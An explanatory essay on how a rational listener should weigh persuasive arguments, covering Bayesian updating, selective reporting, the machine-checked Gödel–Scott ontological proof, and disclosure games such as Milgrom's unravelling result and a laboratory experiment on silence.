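# Persuasion by valid and by manipulative argument: how a persuader's obligations affect what a rational listener should believe

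## What a persuasive argument asks of its listener

In logic, an argument consists of one or more premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. People use arguments to work things out for themselves and to persuade one another. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, has to account for both uses. The second is harder because the listener must judge both the argument and what it means that someone with an aim produced it.

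Suppose a stranger gives a listener an argument for a claim she has always thought false. She goes through it slowly, finds each step compelling and cannot locate a mistake. She also knows that the stranger wrote it to convince her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limitations of the Open Mind* discusses a book in which the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that, in many cases, a person who cannot find the flaw in a compelling counterargument still knows what she knew before. He rejects the view that honesty requires the listener to change her mind because she has no reply. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves are a familiar example. Few people who meet them can say which step fails, but hardly anyone stops believing in motion.

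According to Fantl, the listener may resist a persuasive argument, but this doesn't settle how much her confidence should change, if at all. To work that out, she needs some vocabulary for arguments and a way of measuring belief.

### Valid arguments and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Arguments* (2022) gives a short sound argument: whatever contains water contains hydrogen; the ocean contains water; so the ocean contains hydrogen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an argument that is valid but not sound: every toaster is made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so every toaster is a time-travel device. The premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would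 have to be true as well.

The same article gives an invalid argument whose conclusion was true while John Paul II was alive: every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives there; so he is a pope. The premises were true too, but a Swiss Guard living there would fit them equally well. So a listener who finds a hole in an argument has shown only that it doesn't give its conclusion the kind of support it was meant to give, not that the conclusion is false.

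As Pryor points out in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, a listener who rejects an argument's conclusion is committed to calling the argument unsound, which means that either the conclusion does not follow or at least one premise is false. If she cannot fault the logic, she must doubt a premise. Pryor adds that in philosophy it is never enough just to disagree with someone's conclusion. That is a sensible rule for debate, but it does not settle what the listener should believe. On Fantl's view, she may often reject the conclusion before she can say which premise is false.

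### Credence and odds

Although an argument is either valid or invalid, a person can be more or less confident in a claim. Philosophers use the word "credence" for how probable she takes the claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesian epistemology studies how credences ought to fit together and change. Its rule for changing them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out as the Principle of Conditionalization, has two main steps. The person drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the new evidence rules out, then scales up her credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. The rule requires her to use all the evidence she has just received, not just a convenient part of it, and this condition matters a great deal for persuasion.

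The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In this form, Bayes' rule for a claim H and evidence E is

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). A ratio above 1 raises credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

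*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, so the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick is 3/7, or about 43%. A positive result on a test with rates of 60% and 20% would be equally strong evidence, because only the ratio matters.

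### What the listener learns when someone argues

How strongly an observation supports a conclusion can depend on the rule that produced it. The Monty Hall problem is the standard demonstration, and Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses it. One of three rooms holds $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host then opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. She must decide whether to switch to door 3.

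The contestant has picked door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Whether she should switch to door 3 depends on his rule for opening doors, even though she sees the same empty room under each rule. If he always opens an empty room other than hers, choosing at random when there are two, he would open door 2 half the time when the money is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3. The likelihood ratio favours door 3 by 2 to 1, so her credence in door 3 should be 2/3 and she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 remain equally likely and her credence should be 1/2. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, her credence should be 0 and she should stay.

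She learns that room 2 is empty, and also that a host following a certain rule opened door 2. Similarly, a listener who hears an argument learns its content, and also that this persuader, working under these rules, produced it. She has to apply Bayes' rule to all of this information.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that she starts with a credence of 20% in some claim. She judges that the persuader would come up with an argument this convincing 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. These are the same figures as in the medical test, so her credence should again rise to about 43%. Now suppose she hears the same argument, word for word, from a persuader who is better at defending falsehoods and would come up with one this convincing 90% of the time whether the claim were true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, and her credence should stay at 20%.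 Over a hundred such claims, twenty of them true, the first persuader would produce a convincing argument for 18 true claims and 24 false ones, and the second for 18 true claims and 72 false ones.

Skill at arguing for false claims is what makes a persuader's arguments weaker evidence. If a clumsy persuader could argue convincingly for 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a convincing argument from them would favor its claim by 3 to 1, the same as one from the first persuader. The extreme case is a superhuman persuader, who could convince a given listener of almost any claim, true or false.

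This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes an argument can say that its author wanted to persuade, and then ignore it. Read the Sequences warns against this. To assign a likelihood ratio of 1, the listener must actually judge that the argument would have turned up just as often had the claim been false. The persuader's motives are also irrelevant when she can check the matter herself, as when he points out an error in a sum and she redoes the sum.

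Arguments also raise a difficulty that medical tests do not. Credences that obey the laws of probability assign 1 to every logical truth, so a perfectly rational person would already know everything that follows from what she believes, a demand called logical omniscience. She would learn nothing from the logic of a valid argument, but real people do learn from it, and they are right to. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years, and Einstein had made no new observation, yet he properly became more confident in his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a serious problem for the usual reading of conditionalization.

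An argument can show a human listener a connection she had missed, and the fact that someone was able to produce the argument can also be evidence. How much she should trust an apparent connection depends on how well she can tell a real one from a good imitation, which in turn depends partly on the persuader's skill.

### Why a listener cannot plan to be convinced

The listener who assigned 90% and 30% to the first persuader has also committed herself to a credence if she hears no convincing argument. That outcome has a probability of 10% if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 7. Her odds would fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 28, a credence of about 3%. Before the persuader speaks, she expects a convincing argument with a probability of 42% and none with a probability of 58%. The average of her two possible credences, weighted by those probabilities, is her starting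 credence of 20%.

This is no accident of the numbers. The probability of H is the probability of H together with E plus the probability of H without E. Rewriting each term as a conditional probability gives

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E).

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that a person's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. If she thinks her credence will probably rise a little, she must therefore also allow a small chance that it will fall a lot.

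The essay takes its example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Any one of these inferences might have impressed a spectator who heard it alone, but together they are incoherent, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it.

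The law constrains what the listener herself may expect, but a persuader who knows more than she does can expect a different result. Given the figures above, if he knows that the claim is true, he can expect her credence to end up at about 39% on average; if he knows that it is false, he can expect about 15%. So an argument can still move a rational listener, and on average it moves her towards the truth, provided that her likelihoods are right, though she cannot predict the direction beforehand.

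An argument for a claim can make the claim less credible. In a 2019 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan advises anyone who receives an article supporting a view to ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than expected, and to lower their confidence in the view if it is weaker. By this reasoning, a brilliant friend's mediocre arguments should count against his cause, because he could presumably have found better ones if they existed.

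Peter Gerdes, a commenter on the post, pointed out a case it had missed. An article that is weak for its kind can still support a claim if the listener did not expect any article of that kind. Suppose that a supporting study would appear 80% of the time if a claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that 30% of such studies are weak if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. A listener who gives the claim a 20% chance should move to 50% when she hears only that a study exists. If she then reads it and finds it weak, she should drop to 33%, which is still higher than where she started. Gerdes also doubted that people usually send the best arguments available, since much of what they post is about social standing. If he is right, a friend's poor argument is only slight evidence about his cause.

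Under Bas van Fraassen's related Reflection Principle, a person's credence in a claim, on the supposition that she will later have credence x in it, should already be x. A listener who is certain that tomorrow's lecture will leave her 90% confident in a claim should therefore be 90% confident in it tonight. The best-known counterexamples involve people who expect their own thinking to fail. Someone eating spaghetti today may be sure that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give a low credence to having eaten it, but this gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. So a listener who foresees that she will be convinced, but does not think she should be convinced already, must suspect that something other than good evidence will convince her.

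### The persuader's obligations

The listener has to estimate the 90% and the 30% from what she knows about the persuader's ability, what he stands to gain, and the rules he works under. A persuader's obligation is a rule, known to the listener, that limits what he may say, omit or do. She has to know the rule because otherwise it cannot affect her estimate of how often he would argue this well for something false.

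She may also be unsure whether he keeps it. She might think she is equally likely to be facing either of the two persuaders above, whether or not the claim is true. If so, she should average their rates for false claims, 30% and 90%, which gives 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 2, and her credence rises from 20% to about 27%.

Obligations come in several kinds, and a persuader may be under more than one of them:

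- No obligation: he may say anything, true or false, and leave out whatever he likes.
- No false statements: all that he says must be true, but he chooses which truths to tell, so that the listener gets filtered evidence, true information that reaches her because someone selected it.
- Disclosure of adverse facts: he must also report the facts known to him that count against his claim.
- Commitment in advance: before he knows the facts, he makes a binding choice of how to investigate and report them, much as scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.
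- Submission to a check: he must put his argument, or some part of it, into a form that the listener or someone she trusts can test.

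## A proof certified as valid: Gödel's argument for the existence of God

In the spring of 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel met his colleague Dana Scott at Princeton and asked him to preserve some papers, including a brief sketch of a proof that God exists, in case Gödel fell ill or died. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Gödel asked for confidentiality, but Scott presented a slightly modified version in a logic seminar soon afterwards. Word spread quickly, and philosophers have argued about the proof ever since. About four decades later, two computer scientists used theorem-proving software to confirm that Scott's version is valid. A listener who meets it today need not worry that a clever persuader has hidden an invalid step in it, but its validity doesn't settle what she should believe about God.

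The proof is an ontological argument, which tries to establish God's existence from definitions and abstract principles, without observing the world. Anselm of Canterbury gave an early version almost a thousand years ago. He defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being would be greater if it really existed. Leibniz objected that Anselm had assumed that such a being is possible. Gödel set out to prove that possibility as well as God's existence.

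### Scott's version of the proof

Gödel's proof uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Philosophers often explain these notions with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this account, a claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one. The proof has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. Gödel said little about its meaning except that he intended it in a moral and aesthetic sense.

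Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, list Scott's five axioms. In plain words they are:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that other property is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
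5. Necessary existence is positive.

The argument also uses three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

The proof begins by showing that a God-like being is possible. Suppose there were a positive property that nothing could have. Then anything with this property would necessarily also have its negation, since there could be no counterexample. By axiom 2 the negation would be positive, which axiom 1 forbids. So for every positive property, there could be something that has it. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.

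Next, the proof shows that if a God-like being exists, one exists necessarily. A God-like being has only positive properties, because if it had any other, the negation of that property would be positive and the being would have to have that too, which is a contradiction. By axiom 4, its properties are positive in every possible world, so anything God-like in any world has them all. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being. Necessary existence is also positive, so if there is a God-like being, it has this property, and something God-like must exist in every possible world.

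The last step needs an assumption about the logic itself: if world B is possible from the standpoint of world A, then A is possible from the standpoint of B. Some possible world contains a God-like being, and so must every world that is possible from its standpoint. By the assumption, our world is one of these, so it contains a God-like being too. By the previous step, it follows that a God-like being necessarily exists.

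### What the programs checked

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo first wrote the proof in detail by hand and translated it into a language that theorem provers can read. They used the program Nitpick to confirm that the axioms and definitions are consistent, and two automated provers, LEO-II and Satallax, to derive the theorems. They then repeated the whole argument in two proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle, which accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

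The exercise settled an old dispute over Gödel's reliance on S5, a strong system of modal logic to which critics had objected. In 2014, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* that the most basic modal logic plus the assumption about standpoints is enough, and they called the criticism "provably pointless".

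The title of a 2013 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists*, leaves out the premises. The researchers had verified only that if the axioms are true and the logic is right for the subject, then God exists. They wrote that judging the concepts, definitions and axioms remains a human responsibility.

The conditional is about as secure as such claims get. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, proved it again in a third proof assistant, Lean. He produced the proofs with the help of an AI coding assistant, but Lean checked each of them, so we don't need to rely on the AI to know that they are valid. Likewise, when a human persuader's proof passes such a check, a listener doesn't need to rely on his honesty or skill to know that the conclusion follows.

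### Contradictory axioms

Scott's definition of an essence requires a thing to have any property that is its essence. Gödel's 1970 manuscript leaves this requirement out, and without it his axioms contradict one another. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every other property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If anything had necessary existence, something would then have to be different from itself. But necessary existence is positive, so something could have it, and the axioms therefore imply that something could be different from itself.

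Philosophers discussed the argument for about forty years before LEO-II derived this contradiction in 2013. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe the slow work of understanding the program's derivation and rebuilding it in Isabelle. According to Benzmüller and Scott, the philosopher Robert Adams had noticed the odd essence and some of its undesirable consequences but did not call them an inconsistency. Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, unaware that it prevented a contradiction. Gödel's earlier notes also contain the requirement, and nobody knows whether he meant to drop it.

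Gödel's 1970 argument was nevertheless valid, because its premises contradict each other and so can never all be true while the conclusion is false. An argument from the same axioms to the conclusion that God does not exist is valid for the same reason, so a check of validity alone would have passed both.

Scott's axioms are consistent, but that is a low standard. Nitpick confirmed it by constructing a model with one possible world and one being, which is God-like. The axioms are also true if there is only one possible world and a property counts as positive whenever some chosen object in that world, such as a teapot, has it. The teapot is then God-like. Benzmüller and Scott make a related point about evil. If the axioms are restated for negative properties, they imply that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists, with the same properties as the God-like one. The logic places very few limits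 on what "positive" means. Once the word has Gödel's moral and aesthetic sense, the axioms are substantial claims, and a listener has to ask whether she believes them. She may doubt, for example, that one of the two properties, being left-handed or not being left-handed, must be positive.

### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms also imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Philosophers call this modal collapse, because it removes the difference between what happens to be true and what must be true.

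Suppose that it rained in Vienna this morning. By the main theorem there is a God-like being, and one of its properties is being such that it rained in Vienna this morning. Being God-like is its essence and necessarily implies all its properties, so anything God-like in any possible world also has this property. Every possible world contains a God-like being, so it rained in Vienna this morning in every possible world, which means the rain was necessary. The same reasoning works for any other truth, including truths about what people decide to do.

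In their 2014 paper, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call modal collapse probably the most fundamental criticism of the argument, and note that it can be read as an argument against free will. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel presumably welcomed it. Most listeners will not, but they cannot accept the assumptions that prove God's existence and still reject modal collapse. In his Lean version, Benzmüller found that his proofs of the two results use exactly the same assumptions: all five axioms and the assumption about standpoints.

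### How much certainty passes to the conclusion

The listener is rarely certain of every premise. Call the uncertainty of a claim 1 minus her credence in it. The philosopher Ernest Adams built an account of reasoning on the following rule: if an argument is valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original result to Suppes in 1966. For a conclusion C and premises A1 to An,

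1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A1)) + … + (1 − P(An)).

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a matchbox of length 1. Two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in the box, must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two premises have credences of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

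If a listener gives each of Scott's five axioms a credence of 90% and takes the logic for granted, the uncertainties add up to 50%, so she must give the conclusion at least 50%. If she also gives the assumption about standpoints only 90%, that minimum drops to 40%. If she instead takes the logic for granted and regards the axioms as independent, her credence that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and she must give the conclusion at least that much. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, stress that logic alone does not justify assuming independence. The assumption is doubtful here, since all five axioms concern the same obscure notion of a positive property. If she thinks the axioms are likely to be true or false together, her credence that all five are true could be as high as 90%.

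Valid arguments with more premises can guarantee much less. If an argument has ten premises, each 90% probable, the probability of its conclusion could still be zero. In Edgington's example of a lottery with a million tickets, a listener can be almost sure that any given ticket will lose, but it does not follow that she should believe they will all lose.

Before the computer check, the listener might have been only 80% sure that the conclusion followed from the axioms. Under the rule, that doubt counts as one more premise with an uncertainty of 20%, which would have lowered the guaranteed minimum from 50% to 30%. The check removes nearly all of this doubt but leaves the 50% uncertainty about the axioms.

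### Rejecting a premise

A listener who gives the existence of a God-like being a probability of 5% cannot consistently give the premises of a valid argument for it more than 5% jointly, because the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. If she had given each of the five axioms 90%, she learns from the proof that her credences are inconsistent. The probabilities she gives to each axiom being false must add up to at least 95%, so her average credence in the axioms can be at most 81%. If she keeps four of them at 95%, the fifth can have at most 25%.

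Each of the axioms' other consequences also limits how probable the axioms can jointly be. A listener who gives modal collapse a probability of 1% can give the axioms jointly no more than 1%, whatever she thinks about God. Some philosophers have responded to modal collapse by changing the axiom that, for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. The 1970 axioms are inconsistent, so their joint probability must be zero. Benzmüller found that the contradiction needs only three of them, so the probabilities that each of those three is false must add up to at least 100%. Anyone who thought each of the three was 90% likely to be true was therefore making a mistake, however plausible each one looked.

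Even if the listener decides that Scott's axioms are almost certainly false, these limits allow her to believe in God for other reasons.

Adams's rule requires her to change something, but it does not determine how to divide the change between the premises and the conclusion. Conditionalization is one way to divide it. Suppose that before she saw the connection, she gave the axioms jointly 59% and the conclusion 5%, and treated the two as independent. Then she gave about 56% to the possibility that the axioms are all true and the conclusion is false. The proof rules that possibility out, so she drops it to zero and scales up the rest. Her credence in the conclusion rises from 5% to about 11%, and her joint credence in the axioms falls from 59% to about 7%. If she had started at 50% for the conclusion, she would end at about 71% for it and 42% for the axioms. This is a simplified model, since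 a perfectly rational person would have seen the connection from the start. But if all the listener learns is that the premises imply the conclusion, conditionalizing never lowers her credence in the conclusion or raises her joint credence in the premises.

Which beliefs she should change most depends on which she was surest of to begin with. In mathematics, people are usually far surer of the axioms than of a surprising theorem, so a proof rightly convinces them of the theorem. With Zeno's arguments, people are far surer that the conclusions are false than that the premises are true, so nearly all the loss of confidence falls on the premises.

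### Implication and inference

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a distinction that explains why a valid argument leaves this choice open. Implication is a relation between propositions, such as the premises and conclusion of a valid argument, while inference is something a person does when she changes her beliefs. Logic is about implication, so an argument's validity doesn't establish that someone who believes its premises should go on to believe its conclusion. If she believes P, and believes that P implies Q, but finds Q absurd, the reasonable course may be to stop believing P. Harman also observed that people have no reason to infer most of what their beliefs imply, since doing so would fill their minds with trivialities.

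An argument can even be sound and still give the listener no reason to believe its conclusion. "P, therefore P" is valid, because P cannot be false if P is true, and it is sound if P is true. Yet it should not persuade anyone who doubts P. In the calculation above, the listener already gave no credence to the premise being true and the conclusion false, so the argument rules out nothing she had considered possible.

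This is the plainest case of begging the question, in which a listener would have no reason to accept some premise unless she already accepted the conclusion. Question-begging arguments are usually less obvious. Suppose she is certain of all Scott's assumptions except the axiom that being God-like is positive. Together with the others, this axiom implies that God exists, so she cannot give it more credence than she gives to God's existence. The argument begs the question against her unless she has some reason, other than a belief in God, to accept the axiom.

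Gödel did offer another reason in his notes. He wrote that any combination of positive properties is positive, however many there are, and that being God-like is just the combination of all positive properties. Scott skipped this step and made it an axiom that being God-like is positive. Benzmüller examined a formal version of Gödel's principle and found that it and axiom 1 alone prove that a God-like being is possible, which he says is arguably more than Gödel intended. The proof relies on the odd case of a combination of no properties, and it fails if the principle covers only combinations of at least one. A listener who had accepted the principle because it sounded harmless would have good reason to reexamine it.

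### A persuader bound only to valid form

An obligation to argue validly is easy to satisfy. "Vienna is in Austria; if Vienna is in Austria, God exists; so God exists" is a valid argument, and it remains valid if "God does not exist" replaces "God exists" throughout. Since there is a valid argument for every claim, true or false, the fact that a persuader has produced one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The argument can move the listener only if its premises have some credibility of their own.

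If the persuader is defending a false claim, any valid argument he gives must have at least one false premise. He can no longer hide the mistake in the reasoning, so he has to choose a premise whose falsehood the listener will find hard to recognise. Her first impression that each axiom is 90% likely is therefore weaker evidence when a skilled persuader chose the axioms than when she came across them on her own.

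The persuader has promised the listener only that the conclusion is true if all his premises are. He has not promised that the premises are true, that he believes them, or even that they are consistent. He also doesn't have to tell her what else they imply, so he may present Scott's proof without mentioning modal collapse.

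## A seller who may not lie but may leave things out

A persuader who has to argue validly can still start from false premises. Truth-in-advertising laws instead let sellers choose what to mention but require whatever they state as fact to be true. The buyer therefore receives filtered evidence, which can mislead her even though she can trust every statement the seller makes.

This rule is weak, but it makes persuasion possible. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, considers a persuader who always wants the listener to believe his claim more strongly and who can say anything without penalty. If some message raised her credence, he would send it whether the claim was true or false. A rational listener knows this, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1. Once the law forbids false statements, a seller can say some things only if they are true.

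### The hired arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes two sealed boxes at auction, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Buyers have only imperfect signs of which box it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Above this he lists signs that favour B: it has a blue stamp, it is lighter, and A is shiny. He leaves out every sign that favours A, then reads the sheet aloud to a buyer.

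In the sequel on Read the Sequences, the buyer cannot look at the boxes herself, and the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. Each sign he mentions is real evidence, and she is supposed to use all her evidence. But with enough signs to choose from, it seems he could make her believe whatever he is paid to argue.

The arguer settled on his conclusion when B's owner won the bidding, before he had listed any signs. The conclusion on his sheet is therefore evidence only of who paid more. That could be indirect evidence of where the diamond is, since owners who think they have a good case may be more eager to hire an arguer, or owners who fear that their box is empty may bid higher. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs of both boxes and only then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in B. The inquirer would have written a different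 number if the signs had been different, so a buyer who trusts the inquirer's competence can adopt the 85% figure.

A buyer facing the arguer has to judge from the signs he mentions and from what she can infer about those he left out. How much she can infer depends on how he chose which signs to mention.

### Three heads in ten flips

Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully tells her that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How confident should she be that the coin favours heads?

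A head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so each head the listener learns of doubles the odds of a heads bias, and each tail halves them. If the speaker decided beforehand to report flips 4, 6 and 9 however they landed, and all three were heads, she learns the same thing as if she had watched those flips, and the odds are 8 to 1. If instead he reports every head and no tails, she can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give odds of 1 to 16. Zack Davis works out these two answers in his 2019 essay *Heads I Win, Tails?*, and the same method works for other reporting rules.

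| How the speaker chooses what to report | Odds of a heads bias | Credence in a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 4, 6 and 9, chosen beforehand | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three heads picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.42 to 1 | 59% |
| The last three heads | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The first three heads | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Under this rule, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. It makes no difference which three the speaker names, because he picks them at random. Ten flips of a coin that favours heads produce at least three heads with a probability of 58,848/59,049, or 99.7%. For a coin that favours tails, the probability is 41,385/59,049, or about 70%. The ratio of the two is 1.42, which gives the 59%. Like the contestant in the Monty Hall problem, the listener needs to know the rule used to choose what she is shown.

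Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and each of ten independent signs has a 2/3 chance of pointing to the right box. The buyer knows that the arguer will recite, in random order, every sign that points to B. When she has heard three, her credence in B should be 59%, because there may be more to come. If he then stops and draws his conclusion, she learns that the other seven signs point to A. Having only three signs for B is strong evidence against it, so her credence should fall to 6%. He must have recited at least six signs by the time he finishes for her to favour B.

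Often the listener won't know which rule the speaker follows. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he picked three flips at random beforehand and reported them however they landed, or that he reports every head and no tails. After the report about flips 4, 6 and 9, her credence in a heads bias should be about 51%. This is a little above the midpoint of 89% and 6%, her credences if she knew he followed the first or the second rule, because that exact report is somewhat more likely under the first.

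Davis points out that selective reporting never misleads a Bayesian who knows the rule the speaker uses to choose what to report, but it can badly mislead one who is wrong about that rule. He imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, which should produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips. A speaker could truthfully report only those tails and, if the listener wrongly thought him impartial, convince her that the coin strongly favours tails.

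### How sellers come to reveal mediocre goods

A seller usually picks his own rule for what to disclose, and buyers have to guess it from his interests. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves that in a simple market, a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them still reveals almost everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

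Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number, can prove it at no cost, and earns more when the buyer expects it to be higher.

1. If no seller proved anything, buyers would expect an average quality of 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it.
2. Once they do, the silent sellers are those with a 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2. A seller with a 3 would now do better to prove it.
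3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so a seller with a 2 also does better to prove it.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and a buyer who meets a silent seller should expect a 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. Even a seller with a 2 discloses the 2, because buyers would otherwise take him for a 1.

Milgrom's general proof rests on the law of total expectation. A seller can always prove his exact quality, so he will never settle for a report that leaves a buyer expecting less. But the quality a rational buyer expects after each report, averaged over all sellers, must equal the true average. If some sellers left her expecting more than the truth, others would have to leave her expecting less, which they would not accept. So she ends up expecting the true quality from every seller. The proof assumes that she takes each report into account. If buyers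 resolved to ignore every report, sellers would have no reason to disclose anything, but it would be irrational to ignore a clear proof.

The argument also covers vague claims. If a seller proves only that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should suspect that it barely meets the standard, because the seller would have proved more if he could. Milgrom calls this extreme scepticism, meaning that the buyer reads every gap in the seller's report in the way least favourable to the product.

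### When a silent seller may have nothing to show

Unravelling requires that the seller can prove his claims at little cost, and that the buyer knows what he wants and that he has the information. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer check a seller's claim to have told her everything he knows, but in practice she often cannot do this.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the informed party may have nothing to disclose. In the example above, suppose that 20 sellers in every 100 have no proof of quality, whatever the quality of their product, and that buyers cannot tell them from sellers who are hiding something. The products of these 20 have an average quality of 3. Among the other 80, the 32 with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent. The 52 silent sellers then have an average quality of about 2.1, so a seller with a 2 does slightly better by staying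 silent. Sellers with a 3 or more still disclose. Silence lowers the buyer's estimate from 3 to about 2.1, but it no longer shows that the product is a 1. If only 10 sellers in 100 had no proof, the silent ones would average about 1.7 without the 2s, and a seller with a 2 would go back to disclosing.

Limited attention also hinders full disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts. In the outcome he describes, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. If a seller shows her three of his ten customer reviews and the lowest gives four stars, she should assume that the other seven give four stars or fewer.

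The more facts a seller can choose from, the less a listener learns from the few he picks. If the speaker in the coin example had flipped the coin a hundred times, he would almost certainly have had at least three heads to pick from at random, whichever way the coin was biased. Her credence in a heads bias should then stay at about 50%, compared with 59% after ten flips. Most of the arguments people hear are selected in a similar way. An advertisement or an essay has room for a handful of points, and its author may have had hundreds to choose from.

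### What people infer from silence

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The figures below come from the paper's 2018 revision.

The main sessions had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds. In every round a computer paired them anonymously and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with each number equally likely. One player, the sender, saw the number and could report it or skip, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number, knowing that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to skip. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Some participants kept one role throughout, and others changed roles at random. One group learned the true number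 and their own payoff after each round, and the others got no feedback.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
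| Average unreported number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after no report | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling went most of the way but stopped at senders with a 2, more than half of whom hid their number. Hiding it was the better choice because receivers without feedback guessed about half a point too high when they saw a blank message. On average, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately. Receivers were worse at judging senders. Those without feedback thought that only about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, so they overestimated how many of the unreported numbers were middling. Receivers misjudged senders even when the same people played both roles.

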